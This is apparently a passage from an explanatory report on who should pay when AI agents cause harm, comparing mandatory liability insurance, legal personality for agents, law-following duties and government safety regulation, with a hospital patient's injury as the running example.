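Weil, who warned about the gap in hacking law, argued in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk that companies should have to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect the software and charge careless companies more. Victims could also claim from the insurer if the company went bankrupt.

Critics can point to the faulty update that costs 1 billion yuan in a single night, since no premium can be accurate when nobody knows how likely such an event is. Supporters could start with narrow uses and capped policies, then widen the coverage as insurers collect data. But a duty to insure does not determine when the insured is liable, so it has to accompany one of the other rules.

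### Legal personality for agents

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. An agent with legal personality could own money and buy insurance, and the patient could sue it instead of having to choose between three companies.

If the agent itself were liable, it might own nothing to pay compensation with. The software company could give each agent 1,000 yuan and leave injured patients to share it. A law could require a minimum amount of capital, as some laws do for companies, but the software company would have to provide that money anyway, so it would be simpler to make the software company liable.

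*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights, and that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions. These duties could give courts a standard for judging an agent's conduct, much as traffic rules do for a robotaxi's driving, but a human or company would still have to pay compensation.

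### Safety regulation instead of liability

In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents and argued that voluntary promises were not enough, but they did not ask for new liability rules.

Regulation has a clear advantage over lawsuits when the possible harm is very large. If an agent caused 1,000 deaths, the developer might be unable to compensate the families, and a lawsuit would come too late for the victims. A standard requiring pharmacist approval for blood thinners could also have prevented the patient's injury.

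The Trump administration has taken the opposite position. Stanciuc reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they built. Officials may not know enough to write good standards for a technology that changes every few months, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can choose the cheapest way to prevent it.

That argument assumes that victims can find the right company, prove their claims and collect the money, all of which are difficult when an agent causes the harm. But standards and audits would not cover the patient's medical bills. China's driving rules combine approval, inspection and suspension with compensation. Agents in hospitals also need both oversight and compensation, because neither is enough alone.
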